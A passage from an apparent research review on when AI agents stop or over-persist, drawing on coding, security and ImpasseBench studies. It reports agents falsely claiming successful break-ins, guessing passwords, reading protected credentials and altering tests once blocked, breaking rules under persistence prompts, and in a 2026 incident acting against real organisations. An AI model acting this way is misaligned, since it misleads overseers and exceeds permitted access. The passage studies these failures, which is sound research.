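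The agents' final messages support this reading. In 87% of AutoLab self-stops, the agent said the work was complete, and in 26% it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Only 3% of the messages mentioned time. The claims of an optimum were sometimes wrong, since another run of the same model later did better in 24% of those cases, but they were more reliable than other claims of completion, for which the figure was 46%.

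In about 11% of the self-stops, the agent had not decided to finish. It announced a next step without taking it, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Another run of the same model overtook 66% of these runs. AISI's Inspect harness sends its reminder to proceed in cases like these.

#### What the agents left behind

To estimate how many points agents lost by stopping early, Zheng's team compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped but kept going. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The advantage remained on AutoLab when the team also matched runs on recent progress.

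These figures may overstate the loss. A run may have continued because its agent had a promising idea that the stopped agent lacked, and matching on scores can't rule that out. Forcing a stopped agent to continue would test this more directly, but Zheng and colleagues had only recorded runs to work with. They cite a small experiment from the Infrathon benchmark, in which a harness prompted agents to keep working after they had declared their work complete. Scores rose by 7 to 25%, but in only three selected runs.

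EdgeBench, a benchmark whose harness never lets agents end their own runs, provides broader evidence. Zheng and colleagues calculate from its published curves that, of the gains models made between hours 2 and 12, 31 to 43% came after hour 6. Progress had slowed by then but was still substantial. This share was largest for the GPT models, although GPT-5.5 was among the earliest to stop on AutoLab. The two benchmarks used different model versions and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that stops early can still be capable of further progress.

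A larger token budget does not help an agent that stops because it mistakes a poor result for a finished one. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can package their abilities as cheap, reusable artifacts. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its budget of 5 million tokens before declaring the task complete. Some agents did much better when allowed to continue, but others had delivered poor solutions without running out of tokens.

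#### False claims of success in security tasks

Agents carrying out attacks also stop early, and may claim a break-in that never happened. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three penetration-testing systems on 20 tasks. Each task named a publicly known vulnerability and asked for specific evidence of success, such as a file's contents. The systems ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 with default settings. They claimed success in 132 of 360 runs, but the researchers could confirm only 69.

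Some of the unconfirmed claims were based on guesses or on evidence the agent had obtained without using the named vulnerability. In others, the agent misread the target's response. A system using GPT-5.1 received only a server error after one attack but continued as though its command had run.

The newer model didn't reliably reduce mistaken judgments of success. Yu and colleagues found them in 32% of the failed runs of PentestGPT, one of the three systems, with GPT-4.1 and in 7% with GPT-5.1. In EnIGMA, a system built for CTF tasks, the rate rose from 81% with the older model to 90% with the newer. A short run that ends with a claim of success may have achieved nothing, so anyone running either system needs to check the evidence.

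### Work after success

Coding agents often continue working after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the agent's code after every step and later ran each distinct version through the benchmark's official tests. The agents never saw these tests or their results.

If a run lasts *S* steps and the code first passes at step *F*, the termination lag is *S* − *F*, and its share of the run is (*S* − *F*)/*S*. A run that first has a correct fix at step 30 and ends at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run. The table gives medians for runs that ended with a correct fix on two versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The last column covers all runs that had a correct fix at some point.

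| Model and test set | Step cap | Steps after first correct fix | Share of run | Fix broken and not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 100 | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 100 | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 250 | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 250 | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 100 | 6 | 36% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 100 | 10 | 54% | not given |

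The agents spent 48 to 63% of these later steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15 to 29% on reading code. Some of this is sensible, because an agent that can't see the official tests doesn't know whether its fix is correct. If it always stopped after its first edit, it would often submit a wrong one. For Qwen3-Coder on the Verified set, the first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct fix. The figure was 38% for Seed-OSS, a fifth model that Cim and colleagues tested on harder tasks with a cap of 150 steps. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what a perfect stopping rule could save, and a real agent would save less because it would need some of those steps to check its work.

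Later edits sometimes broke a correct fix. This happened in 39% of the Multilingual runs where Laguna-XS.2 had found one. The model repaired most of the damage, but 8% of the runs that had once had a correct fix ended unsolved. It solved 48% of the tasks overall, and stopping each run at its first correct fix would have raised that to about 52%. The agents could not have followed that rule, because only the hidden tests showed when a fix was correct. But if the harness saves every version, someone can still recover the lost fix.

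At most 4% of successful runs in any setting reached the step or context limit, so these agents nearly always stopped on their own. Cim's team ran each task only once, and three of the five models are small open-weight models that may check their work less efficiently than larger ones. GPT-6 Luna added only six steps in the typical successful run.

### Repetition of failed commands

A security agent that has not found the flag has nothing to submit, and it often spends its remaining turns on failed attempts. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten relatively easy capture-the-flag machines, with three attempts at each and a cap of 60 steps. They excluded models priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The best of the ten, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the intermediate checkpoints on average.

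Al-Kaswan and colleagues read transcripts and concluded that agents "tend to lack perseverance." The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then got lost. Some gave up, while others repeated failing commands or started over. The agents rarely saved intermediate results on the attacking machine, so they often had to redo work.

Most of the agents kept working but stopped making progress, so the word "perseverance" doesn't describe their main problem well. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 of its 60 steps on average, and MiniMax-M1 and MiMo-V2 Flash used nearly all of theirs. Only Grok Code Fast 1, which averaged 23 steps, and Qwen3-Next 80B, which averaged 31, stopped much sooner. The 20-step figure is also based on fairly cheap models, mostly from 2025. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still advancing through a simulated network after 100 million tokens.

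Yu's team found repeated mistakes in two-thirds of the 291 failed runs it audited. In one of them, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 retried a failed file edit despite an explicit instruction from the harness not to. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5.1 lowered the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes from 76% to 39% in PentestAgent, but raised it from 52% to 82% in PentestGPT. How often a model repeats mistakes can therefore depend on the system around it. The comparison covers only failed runs, though, and PentestGPT failed less often with GPT-5.1, so its remaining failed runs may have been harder.

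*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI safety bodies from several countries, compares two models, called E and F, that could end a run by calling a "give_up" tool. Both were tested on Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Model E hit the cap in about 81% of its failed runs, while Model F hit it in only 19% because it usually gave up first.

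Model E's extra work achieved little. Doubling its budget to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, and both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million. In 29% of its runs, Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12% for Model F. In 55% of its runs, consecutive pieces of reasoning were more than 75% alike, compared with 4% for Model F.

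Model E nevertheless solved slightly more Cybench tasks, about 10% against 8%. Almost all of its successes came early, so the time it spent on long failed runs doesn't explain the lead. A model that solves more tasks can still be worse at stopping when it is making no progress.

Some of Model E's apparent persistence wasn't deliberate either. Seah and colleagues describe a run in which it wrote that it was giving up and wrote out the call to the give-up tool as text. The run didn't end, so it produced the same text on the next turn.

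### Changes of approach

Telling whether an agent is repeating itself or has really changed its approach requires looking at the assumption behind a command as well as its text. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count a new username, path, wordlist or command option as a different approach. It compares an older and a newer version of PentestGPT on three vulnerable machines.

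In the older version, the model Kimi K2.5 proposed commands and a person typed them in without influencing the plan. It solved the easiest machine in all five attempts but stalled in all three attempts at the other two. In each stalled run, it kept trying a tactic that wasn't working. On one machine, the password was the name of a file, but the agent mistook decoy text inside the file for it. The agent then spent about ten rounds guessing login credentials over SSH, a remote-login service.

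The newer version ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8 and a cap of 30 or 40 planning decisions, depending on the machine. It solved all three machines in all nine standard runs and averaged about nine decisions on each of the two harder ones. In another run on the machine called Bob, it tested a route to administrator access through the web server's control commands, ruled it out, and got in with a password it had recovered elsewhere.

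Lovelace and colleagues changed the model, the harness and the memory system together, so they can't tell whether the model or the harness made the difference. Solutions to all three machines are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, failed differently on a longer target, a machine called Enigma. It made three attempts and used up its cap of 60 decisions each time without getting in. It never assigned itself the same task twice, but it kept dividing the machine's two exposed services into smaller things to list and test. In two of the runs, the final record contains no attempt at an exploit. A rule that detects identical commands would have missed this lack of progress toward an attack.

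The harness can make an agent more likely to switch approaches. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), the original PentestGPT spent an average of 12.4 steps on one line of attack before moving on. A successor that tracks the difficulty of each line moved on after 5.1 steps and explored 7.8 lines per machine instead of 3.2. On one machine, an agent without this tracking made 47 failed attempts to crack passwords and never considered getting in through a flaw in the login check.

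An agent can also switch too soon and abandon an attack that would have worked. *MazeRunner* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, lists this as a separate type of failure, "premature abandonment." *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had found a way around a website's input filter by step 31. It then spent much of its remaining time searching the site's images for the flag, until it reached the cap of 50 steps.

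That example comes from a test on 30 web challenges. GPT-5 solved 19 of them in each of three harnesses, counting a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19, using Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt per challenge. The older GPT-4.1 solved only 9.

Longer runs alone would not have removed that ceiling. All three cross-site scripting challenges, which involve planting code in a web page, required a browser to run the code, and no agent had one. Another challenge required sending requests almost simultaneously, which the GPT-5 harnesses couldn't do. In other cases, the agents looked for standard technical flaws and missed an error in how the application was designed to work.

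The agents could declare a challenge unsolvable, but the simplest GPT-5 harness often ran to the 50-step cap when it failed. A version with a separate planner gave up after about 40 steps on average and still solved 19 challenges. It was also more consistent across repeated runs of the same challenge, succeeding in 53 of 90 runs compared with 45 for the simplest harness. Bouchari and colleagues found that successful runs took only about 11 steps on average in all three harnesses. Giving up early saved the planner version money without reducing the number of challenges it solved, at least within the 50-step cap.

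### How far the type of task explains the difference

The type of task may partly explain why some agents stop early and others don't stop on their own. This is an inference, since none of these studies ran the same models in the same harness on different types of task.

On AutoLab, an agent has a presentable result early on and can nearly always improve it, so it must decide when the result is good enough. In a CTF task, an agent without the flag has nothing to present, so it can only continue or admit failure. This may be why failed runs last so long. Seah's team describes tests in which failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs averaged 28. A coding agent is in between, because it has a plausible fix but can't see the tests the fix must pass. Checking the fix repeatedly is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, even when the fix was right from the start.

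A search task may resemble a CTF in this respect, because the agent can always look for one more source. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) asks agents to find and combine clinical evidence. In the version where agents had to search without access to the published review, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer, and three of the four agents often searched until they reached the cap of 40 messages. The lower cap had cut off 42 runs by these three agents, and the researchers reran those items with a cap of 80. On the second try, 15 runs finished within 40 messages, 20 finished after more than 40, and 7 reached the new cap. Chance clearly has a large effect on when an agent stops, so a single run is weak evidence of when a model tends to stop.

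Task type doesn't fully explain when agents stop. On the same AutoLab tasks, GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs on its own, while GLM-5.2 ended only 38%. Models E and F also behaved very differently on the same CTF tasks, and adding a planner made GPT-5 give up sooner on the same challenges.

A test capped at 50 or 60 steps also can't show whether an agent would have given up at step 70, changed its approach at step 200 or repeated itself for a thousand turns. The security results therefore describe how agents, many of them older models, work within a low step limit. AutoLab and FrontierSWE allowed hours of work and are better evidence on voluntary stopping, but their tasks give partial credit, unlike security tasks in which the agent must find a single flag.

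## Why agents keep trying after they have seen the task is blocked

Over-persistence means continuing after an agent's own observations show that it can't finish the task by permitted means. For example, an agent may learn early in a run that the file it has to edit belongs to another user, and keep trying after every permitted way of getting access has failed. In an experiment with 19,371 runs, agents that needed outside help made about 39 more tool calls on average after they had such evidence, and a third of these runs lasted until they hit the limit.

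Agents probably keep trying for several reasons. Experiments show that prompts and harness messages demanding completion make agents work longer and break more rules, and that giving them a clear way to hand a task back makes them stop sooner. Training that rewards only completion is a likely deeper cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence that clear goals, such as flags, contribute is weaker. Agents may also keep trying because they forget their failures during compaction, but this explanation is so far only plausible.

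### The incentive to try again

Developers train coding agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, such as writing code that passes a task's tests. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and any other ending earns 0, even an accurate report that the task is blocked. If there is also no penalty for extra effort, trying again is never worse than stopping, however small the chance of success.

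A simple example shows how much depends on the cost of effort. Suppose a task is solvable with probability 0.8, and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others. After *n* failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

0.8 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.2)

and the next attempt succeeds with 0.05 times that probability.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
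|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 59% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 34% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.1% |

After 60 failures, the task is probably unsolvable, and the next attempt has only about a 0.008 probability of success. Trying again is still worthwhile if there is no penalty for attempts. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.01 of the reward, the penalty exceeds the expected gain, and the agent should have stopped after 55 failures.

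Rewarding accurate reports would not by itself stop agents from retrying blocked tasks. An agent that gets a reward of 0.3 for correctly reporting a blocked task can make every attempt the limit allows, report on the last turn, and get the same reward. To make stopping earlier worthwhile, training also has to reduce the reward for extra steps. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines good stopping in a way that can reduce the reward with every further step.

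The argument shows which behavior would earn the most reward, but a model may learn something else. Real training also limits run length, and some researchers penalize long reasoning. So the argument needs evidence that changing what a model is trained on changes how readily it gives up.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search for information to answer questions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch refused to answer only 0.5% of the time when every training question had an answer, but 52% of the time when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Their accuracy fell from 47% to 31%, so they probably gave up on many questions they could have answered. In a "cold-start" version, which usually means that the model first learns from worked examples, the same share of unanswerable questions raised refusals to only 1.8%, so earlier training can apparently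 outweigh the incentive to refuse.

Training can also teach a model to give up on the right tasks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) tested a model that had learned to decline some tasks by forcing it to attempt them. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it failed 99% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 85% of all tasks. Honest reporting may be harder to train reliably. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to disclose a failed attempt can differ between training runs, even when the runs share much of their earlier training.

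These studies are about declining a question or admitting a wrong answer, which is simpler than deciding when to end a long run. They make the incentive explanation credible, but they don't show how much of the over-persistence in deployed agents it explains.

### How ImpasseBench identifies a blocked run

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured over-persistence directly in *Knowing When to Stop*. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and interferes with each in up to twelve ways. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can run commands and edit files.

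| Type of blocker | Blockers | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; write-protected source code; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Try permitted remedies, then report what outside help is needed |
| Verification limit | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the fix and report that it is untested |
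| Temporary fault | A version-control command fails once; the sandbox fails twice | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

Most of the analysis concerns the six persistent barriers, where the agent needs outside help. To decide when an agent should have known it needed help, the researchers wrote a card for each blocker, listing the observations required to reach that conclusion. A program compared each tool call and its output with the card. The first step that completes the list is *t*\*, the point of sufficient evidence.

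The evidence needed to count an agent as having seen that the task is blocked depends on how ambiguous the first error is. A message that the file system is read-only is enough by itself. For write-protected source code, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen that the file belongs to the administrator account or failed to change its permissions. For a missing package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install the package. For a lost sandbox, the agent must have received three connection errors in a row, because the temporary fault produces two before it clears.

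These rules establish what information was in the transcript. They don't show what the model concluded from it or rule out a clever repair. But they are a much better basis than a fixed number of steps for judging whether an agent stopped at the right time, because an agent fails if it quits at the first error when the fault is temporary or never quits when the barrier is persistent.

Agents had 80 steps, which are roughly what this reference calls turns. They could end a run honestly at any time by calling a completion tool and marking the work as unverified. The harness did not send agents back to work when they did this.

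### What agents did after they had the evidence

Eight models produced the 19,371 runs. Nearly all the runs were in matched pairs, where the same model faced the same task and blocker once with the basic tools and once with an added tool for asking a human for help.

With the basic tools, agents collected enough evidence that the task was blocked in 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier. In the 4,271 pairs where both runs reached that point, agents using the basic tools got there at step 7.5 on average, then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only 20% ended the run within ten steps, and 34.0% used up all 80. The agents could stop promptly when they had something to hand in, as only 1.5% of runs on the same tasks without a blocker hit a limit.

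Because of the 80-step cap, the average of 38.9 calls underestimates how long agents would continue without a limit. If the 34% that reached the cap had each made another 500 calls, the average would have been about 209.

Models differed widely. The second column of the table gives the success rate on unblocked tasks, and the other columns cover 543 runs per model with persistent barriers.

| Model | Unblocked tasks solved | Calls after evidence | Hit a limit, basic tools | Hit a limit, with help tool | Made an undesired request, basic tools |
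|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56 | 41% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 60 | 49% | 12% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66 | 90% | 26% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 68 | 87% | 14% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 22 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 15 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

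The two best models and the two weakest almost never hit a limit, while the four in the middle often did, so ability doesn't explain the pattern. Models from the same family behaved alike, which suggests that differences in training matter, although the experiment did not compare training methods. The Qwen models mostly declared their work complete but unverified. Under the benchmark's rules, this was the appropriate ending in 97% of the runs for the 30-billion-parameter version.

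Agents were more likely to stop when nothing worked at all. Among runs with the basic tools, 75% ended appropriately after an early loss of the sandbox, but only 18% did when the source code was write-protected. An agent facing write-protected code can still run commands, copy files and look for other routes, so it always has something left to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped sooner when the sandbox was gone, making only 13 calls after seeing evidence that the task was blocked, compared with its average of 56.

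Two models, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, don't fit this pattern. With the sandbox gone, Haiku still made 74 more calls on average and Kimi made 71. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's.

Some agents also continued when the reported bug was already gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a limit in 55% of these runs, Kimi in 42% and Haiku in 36%. An agent in this situation gets no error, but it can't make the change the task asks for. The tool for requesting help made no clear difference here.

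### A way to hand the task back

The added tool, "escalate_to_human", ended the run and filed a ticket describing the blocker, the fixes already tried and the help needed. The agent also had instructions to use this tool for infrastructure problems it could not solve.

Among the pairs with sufficient evidence in both runs, the tool cut the share hitting a limit from 34.0% to 6.7% and the average number of later calls from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents had sufficient evidence at the same step as before, so the tool changed what they did with it. Haiku's average number of calls after an early sandbox loss fell from 74 to 3.

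The new tool and its instructions probably helped because they made clear that an unfinished task was an acceptable result. Agents could already end a run honestly, so they had not kept going for lack of an exit. Chen and colleagues added the tool and the instructions together, so they can't say which mattered more.

The tickets suggest that the agents that asked for help understood what was wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the tickets without knowing which model had written each one, and found that 99.7% fully described the blocker. It rated 74% sufficient for a person to act on. Most of the others left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra rated its own tickets highest, at 92%, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with those of human readers.

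#### Undesired requests

Some agents tried to get around the barrier in ways the task did not permit. The researchers counted attempts to guess passwords, read protected credentials, remove or skip existing tests, or make the tests run substitute code, including attempts the system refused.

In the matched pairs, 166 of the 4,271 runs with the basic tools (3.9%) contained such a request after the agent had sufficient evidence that the task was blocked, and none contained one earlier. With the help tool, the number fell to 29 (0.7%). Password guessing fell from 110 runs to 14, and reading credentials fell from 78 to 11. Substituting code in the tests stayed at 5 runs.

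The early evidence of a block partly explains when agents made undesired requests, because most of a long run came after that evidence. An agent also has little reason to guess a password before it has been refused access. But long runs alone don't produce these requests. Haiku hit the limit far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash yet made undesired requests far less often, and the researchers detected none in the runs on unblocked tasks.

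Undesired requests can come late in a run. In one Gemini 3.5 Flash run, the agent had enough evidence at step 13 that the source code was write-protected. It tried to guess credentials at step 69, inserted substitute code into a test file at step 74 and reached the limit at step 80. When it had the help tool on the same task, it filed a ticket at step 43. The tool may have reduced undesired requests simply by ending runs sooner, which left fewer opportunities to make them.

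Chen and colleagues call these workarounds "desperate," but they measured tool calls, not anything like an emotion. The incentive argument is a simpler explanation. Once the permitted attempts have almost no chance of success, a forbidden one may have the best remaining chance, and a model may try it if training did not penalize such attempts enough.

#### Handing back too early

The help tool also led some agents to give up on problems that would have gone away. In 10 of 816 runs with the temporary sandbox fault, the agent asked for help although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls. None of the ten runs delivered any code, and all failed the hidden tests. Nine were Terra runs and one was a Kimi run.

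All ten agents first encountered the error while using the file editor. Another 14 Terra and Kimi runs encountered it the same way and continued. All 14 produced a fix, and eight of the fixes passed the tests. Most of the 14 switched to the command line without trying the editor again, so a rule that requires the agent to repeat the exact failed action would be too narrow.

There were only ten premature handoffs, compared with nearly 1,200 runs that no longer hit a limit, but that ratio reflects the benchmark's mix of six persistent barriers and two temporary faults. The same tool could do more harm than good where most errors are brief network failures. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

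### Pointing out the evidence

Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 20% of its runs with persistent barriers. The researchers therefore added a monitor to the harness that checks tool outputs for a combination that suggests the task is blocked, such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change. The monitor then adds a message that lists these observations and prompts the model to consider what work is still possible, though the model can still continue.

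On 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers each, the monitor increased how often the agent asked for help, from 16% of runs to 43%. After each request, a script removed the barrier and let the agent resume. The share of tasks the agent eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

The monitor helped mainly with file-permission problems. With write-protected source code, requests for help rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. The monitor did not send reminders for connection errors, so requests did not rise when the sandbox disappeared, going from 62 to 59. On tasks without a blocker, the success rate was 50% without the monitor and 49% with it. The monitor never intervened in those runs, so the difference is noise, but the sample was too small to meet the researchers' standard for ruling out harm.

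This experiment is better evidence about asking for help than about long runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used up its steps even without the monitor. The monitor only reduced the average number of steps the agent took after seeing evidence that the task was blocked from 15.8 to 12.1, and nobody has shown that it would shorten runs by a model such as Haiku, which usually runs to the limit.

### Prompts that ask for persistence

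Model developers have often advised their customers to tell agents to keep going. OpenAI's April 2025 guide for GPT-4.1 included three reminders for agents, one of which was to keep going. OpenAI credited the three together with raising an internal coding score by close to 20%. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes sample prompt text for customers who want more persistence, with the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty." Anthropic recommends telling an agent to "be as persistent and autonomous as possible" when its token budget is running low, so that it saves its progress and does not wind down early.

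These prompts address the tendency of many agents to stop while they could still make progress. The GPT-5 guide also advises customers to state when the agent should stop and when it may hand the task back. Someone who copies only the persistence block tells the agent to keep going without giving it those conditions.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives more attention to stopping. It recommends explicit stopping conditions and a section of "stop rules" on when to retry, fall back on another method, abstain, ask or stop. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns of the opposite problem, that the model may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Instructions written for one model can therefore be wrong for the next. The makers of the code editor Cursor found that instructions to be thorough, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search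 repeatedly on small tasks.

Two experiments tested instructions to finish the task. In one, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models three office-system tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. The share of runs that broke a rule was 29% with the basic harness. It rose to 58% when the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to see the task through and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it tried to stop. The basic harness already contained a completion instruction, so the comparison probably understates the effect of such prompts.

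The same prompts improved results on solvable tasks. On ten difficult optimization problems, agents made 32.5 tool calls per run instead of 12.8 and submitted a valid solution in 79% of runs instead of 60%. Solution quality, on a normalized scale, was 0.63 with the basic harness, 0.65 with the added sentence and 0.78 after the reminders. The full gain had appeared by the fourth reminder. A developer who measures only performance on solvable tasks would have good reason to adopt these prompts and would not see the harm they do on blocked tasks.

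The second experiment separates the opening instruction from the reminders. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 97 workplace scenarios in which keeping a rule meant stopping short of the goal. With the persistence instructions and reminders, the median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. When the rule was in an internal document, the share of runs that broke it rose from 32% to 44%. The agent had seen the relevant passage in 99% of the violations with persistence, so ignorance of the rule was rarely the reason.

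In half of the cases where a model broke a rule only under the persistence condition, it did so before the harness had sent any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough. The researchers also tested a version in which the harness resumed the run with an automated notice but no instruction to continue. Violations in that version differed significantly from the ordinary condition in only one of 24 comparisons, so the effect came mostly from the demand to finish rather than from resuming the run after the model stopped.

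These are the most direct tests of a cause of over-persistence, but the blocker was a rule rather than a technical fault, and the main outcome was rule-breaking rather than run length. Nearly all the models were open-weight. The researchers also caution that persistence added by a prompt may differ from persistence acquired in training. They attribute the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, to persistence acquired in training.

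### Harnesses that send the agent back to work

Commercial coding agents now include features that keep a run going. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user can set a goal or install a stop hook. Anthropic says both act after every turn and can start another. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests prompting its coding agent Codex to complete an objective "without stopping until" it reaches a verifiable end state.

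If that end state is impossible, the instruction gives the agent no other condition for stopping. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* therefore recommends defining "blocked" and "still uncertain" as well as "done." One of its examples asks the agent to work on an unreliable test until it has either fixed it or can explain what is preventing progress. With that wording, an accurate report of a blocker completes the goal instead of leaving it unmet.

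The optimization experiment shows that reminders from a harness can cause a large share of the extra work, but they can't explain the long runs in ImpasseBench, where the agents were free to stop.

### Clear win conditions

A flag gives an agent a precise test of success, which may discourage it from settling for less. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a study of ten hacking exercises by the security firms Wiz Research and Irregular, says that a strict criterion pushes agents to keep working after a few partial discoveries. Without one, agents tended to exaggerate minor findings and report vulnerabilities that weren't there.

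This is an observation, not a controlled comparison. A controlled test would give the same agents the same target with and without a flag and record when they stopped. It would also need to include impossible targets, because users want the extra persistence when the target is solvable.

An agent can keep trying for a long time without success even when there is no flag to find. Wiz Research and Irregular also asked an agent to find out how an intruder had entered a real company's system, and gave it three web directories that an earlier scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, trying one sophisticated attack after another on those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched it ran a wider scan, found an exposed management page and logged in with the default password, all in about five minutes.

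That task could be completed, but the agent was searching in the wrong place, and the information it started with may have narrowed its search. An agent may be unable to tell a wrong approach from an impossible task, because both produce repeated failures. Here, the agent should have kept trying but changed its approach.

### Failures lost in compaction

Compaction could cause over-persistence if the summary leaves out failed attempts, because the agent would then try them again as if they were new. OpenAI says Codex summarizes relevant information and discards less relevant details, and a failed command may look like a minor detail. Anthropic describes a related technique that deletes old tool results but keeps a record that each call took place. The agent's context may then show that it tried to change a file's permissions, but not that the system refused.

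Compaction preserves the instruction to finish better than the evidence that the task is blocked. In the harness used for *Unfinished-Bench*, the model summarizes the earlier conversation but keeps the first message, which contains the task. Codex likewise keeps a user's goal as a persistent objective. After several rounds of compaction, an agent could have the exact wording of the task but only a vague account of why it can't be completed.

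This mechanism is plausible for runs of hundreds of turns, but it still needs a direct test, such as running the same blocked tasks with summaries that either keep or omit the failures. Agents can also persist too long when no information has been lost. In the monitor experiment, the original error messages remained in the transcript, but the model asked for help much more often when the harness gathered them into one message. The model apparently made less use of the errors when they were spread across a long transcript.

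### Poor judgment of what is solvable

An agent may also continue because it overestimates its chance of success. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were poor at predicting whether they would succeed, even on simple questions. In the team's own tests on medical diagnosis and mathematics, untrained models often stopped too early or too late.

Models trained on pairs of nearly identical cases chose better stopping points than both the original models and models trained without such pairs. In one medical pair, the last question to the patient yields the information needed for a diagnosis in the first conversation, while a different last question in the second does not. The model learns to stop in the first case and continue in the second, along with a written explanation of why. Because the two conversations are otherwise the same, the model can't succeed with a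 shortcut such as stopping whenever a conversation is long.

That result shows that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to stop, but only when the agent is deciding whether it has enough information to answer. On a blocked task, the agent must judge whether any permitted action could still work. ImpasseBench comes closer to testing that judgment, but its results don't establish why agents keep trying. An agent that repeatedly tries to edit a protected file may expect the next attempt to work, or it may recognize that it can't edit the file and continue because its prompt or training favors action.

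The help tool led most of the models that had been running to the limit to hand the task back, although it gave them no new information about the blocker, which suggests that misjudgment is not the whole explanation. To test whether agents overestimate their chances or continue despite knowing they are low, researchers could ask them at regular intervals how likely they are to succeed and compare the answers with what they do next. Better calibration would help an agent that continues after estimating its chance at 60%, but not one that continues after estimating it at 1%.

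## When continued trying takes agents outside their task

If an agent keeps working after every permitted approach has failed, it has only forbidden ones left to try. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed security tests in which agents had gone outside their tasks and acted against real organizations. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible or appeared to be, and long runs gave them time to find and carry out workarounds. There were other causes too. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar workarounds in training, its agents encouraged one another, and some of Anthropic's agents had no accepted way to quit. It is hard to say how much a lower budget would have helped, because only OpenAI reported how agents with different budgets behaved, and it published little of that comparison.

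### How the search widens

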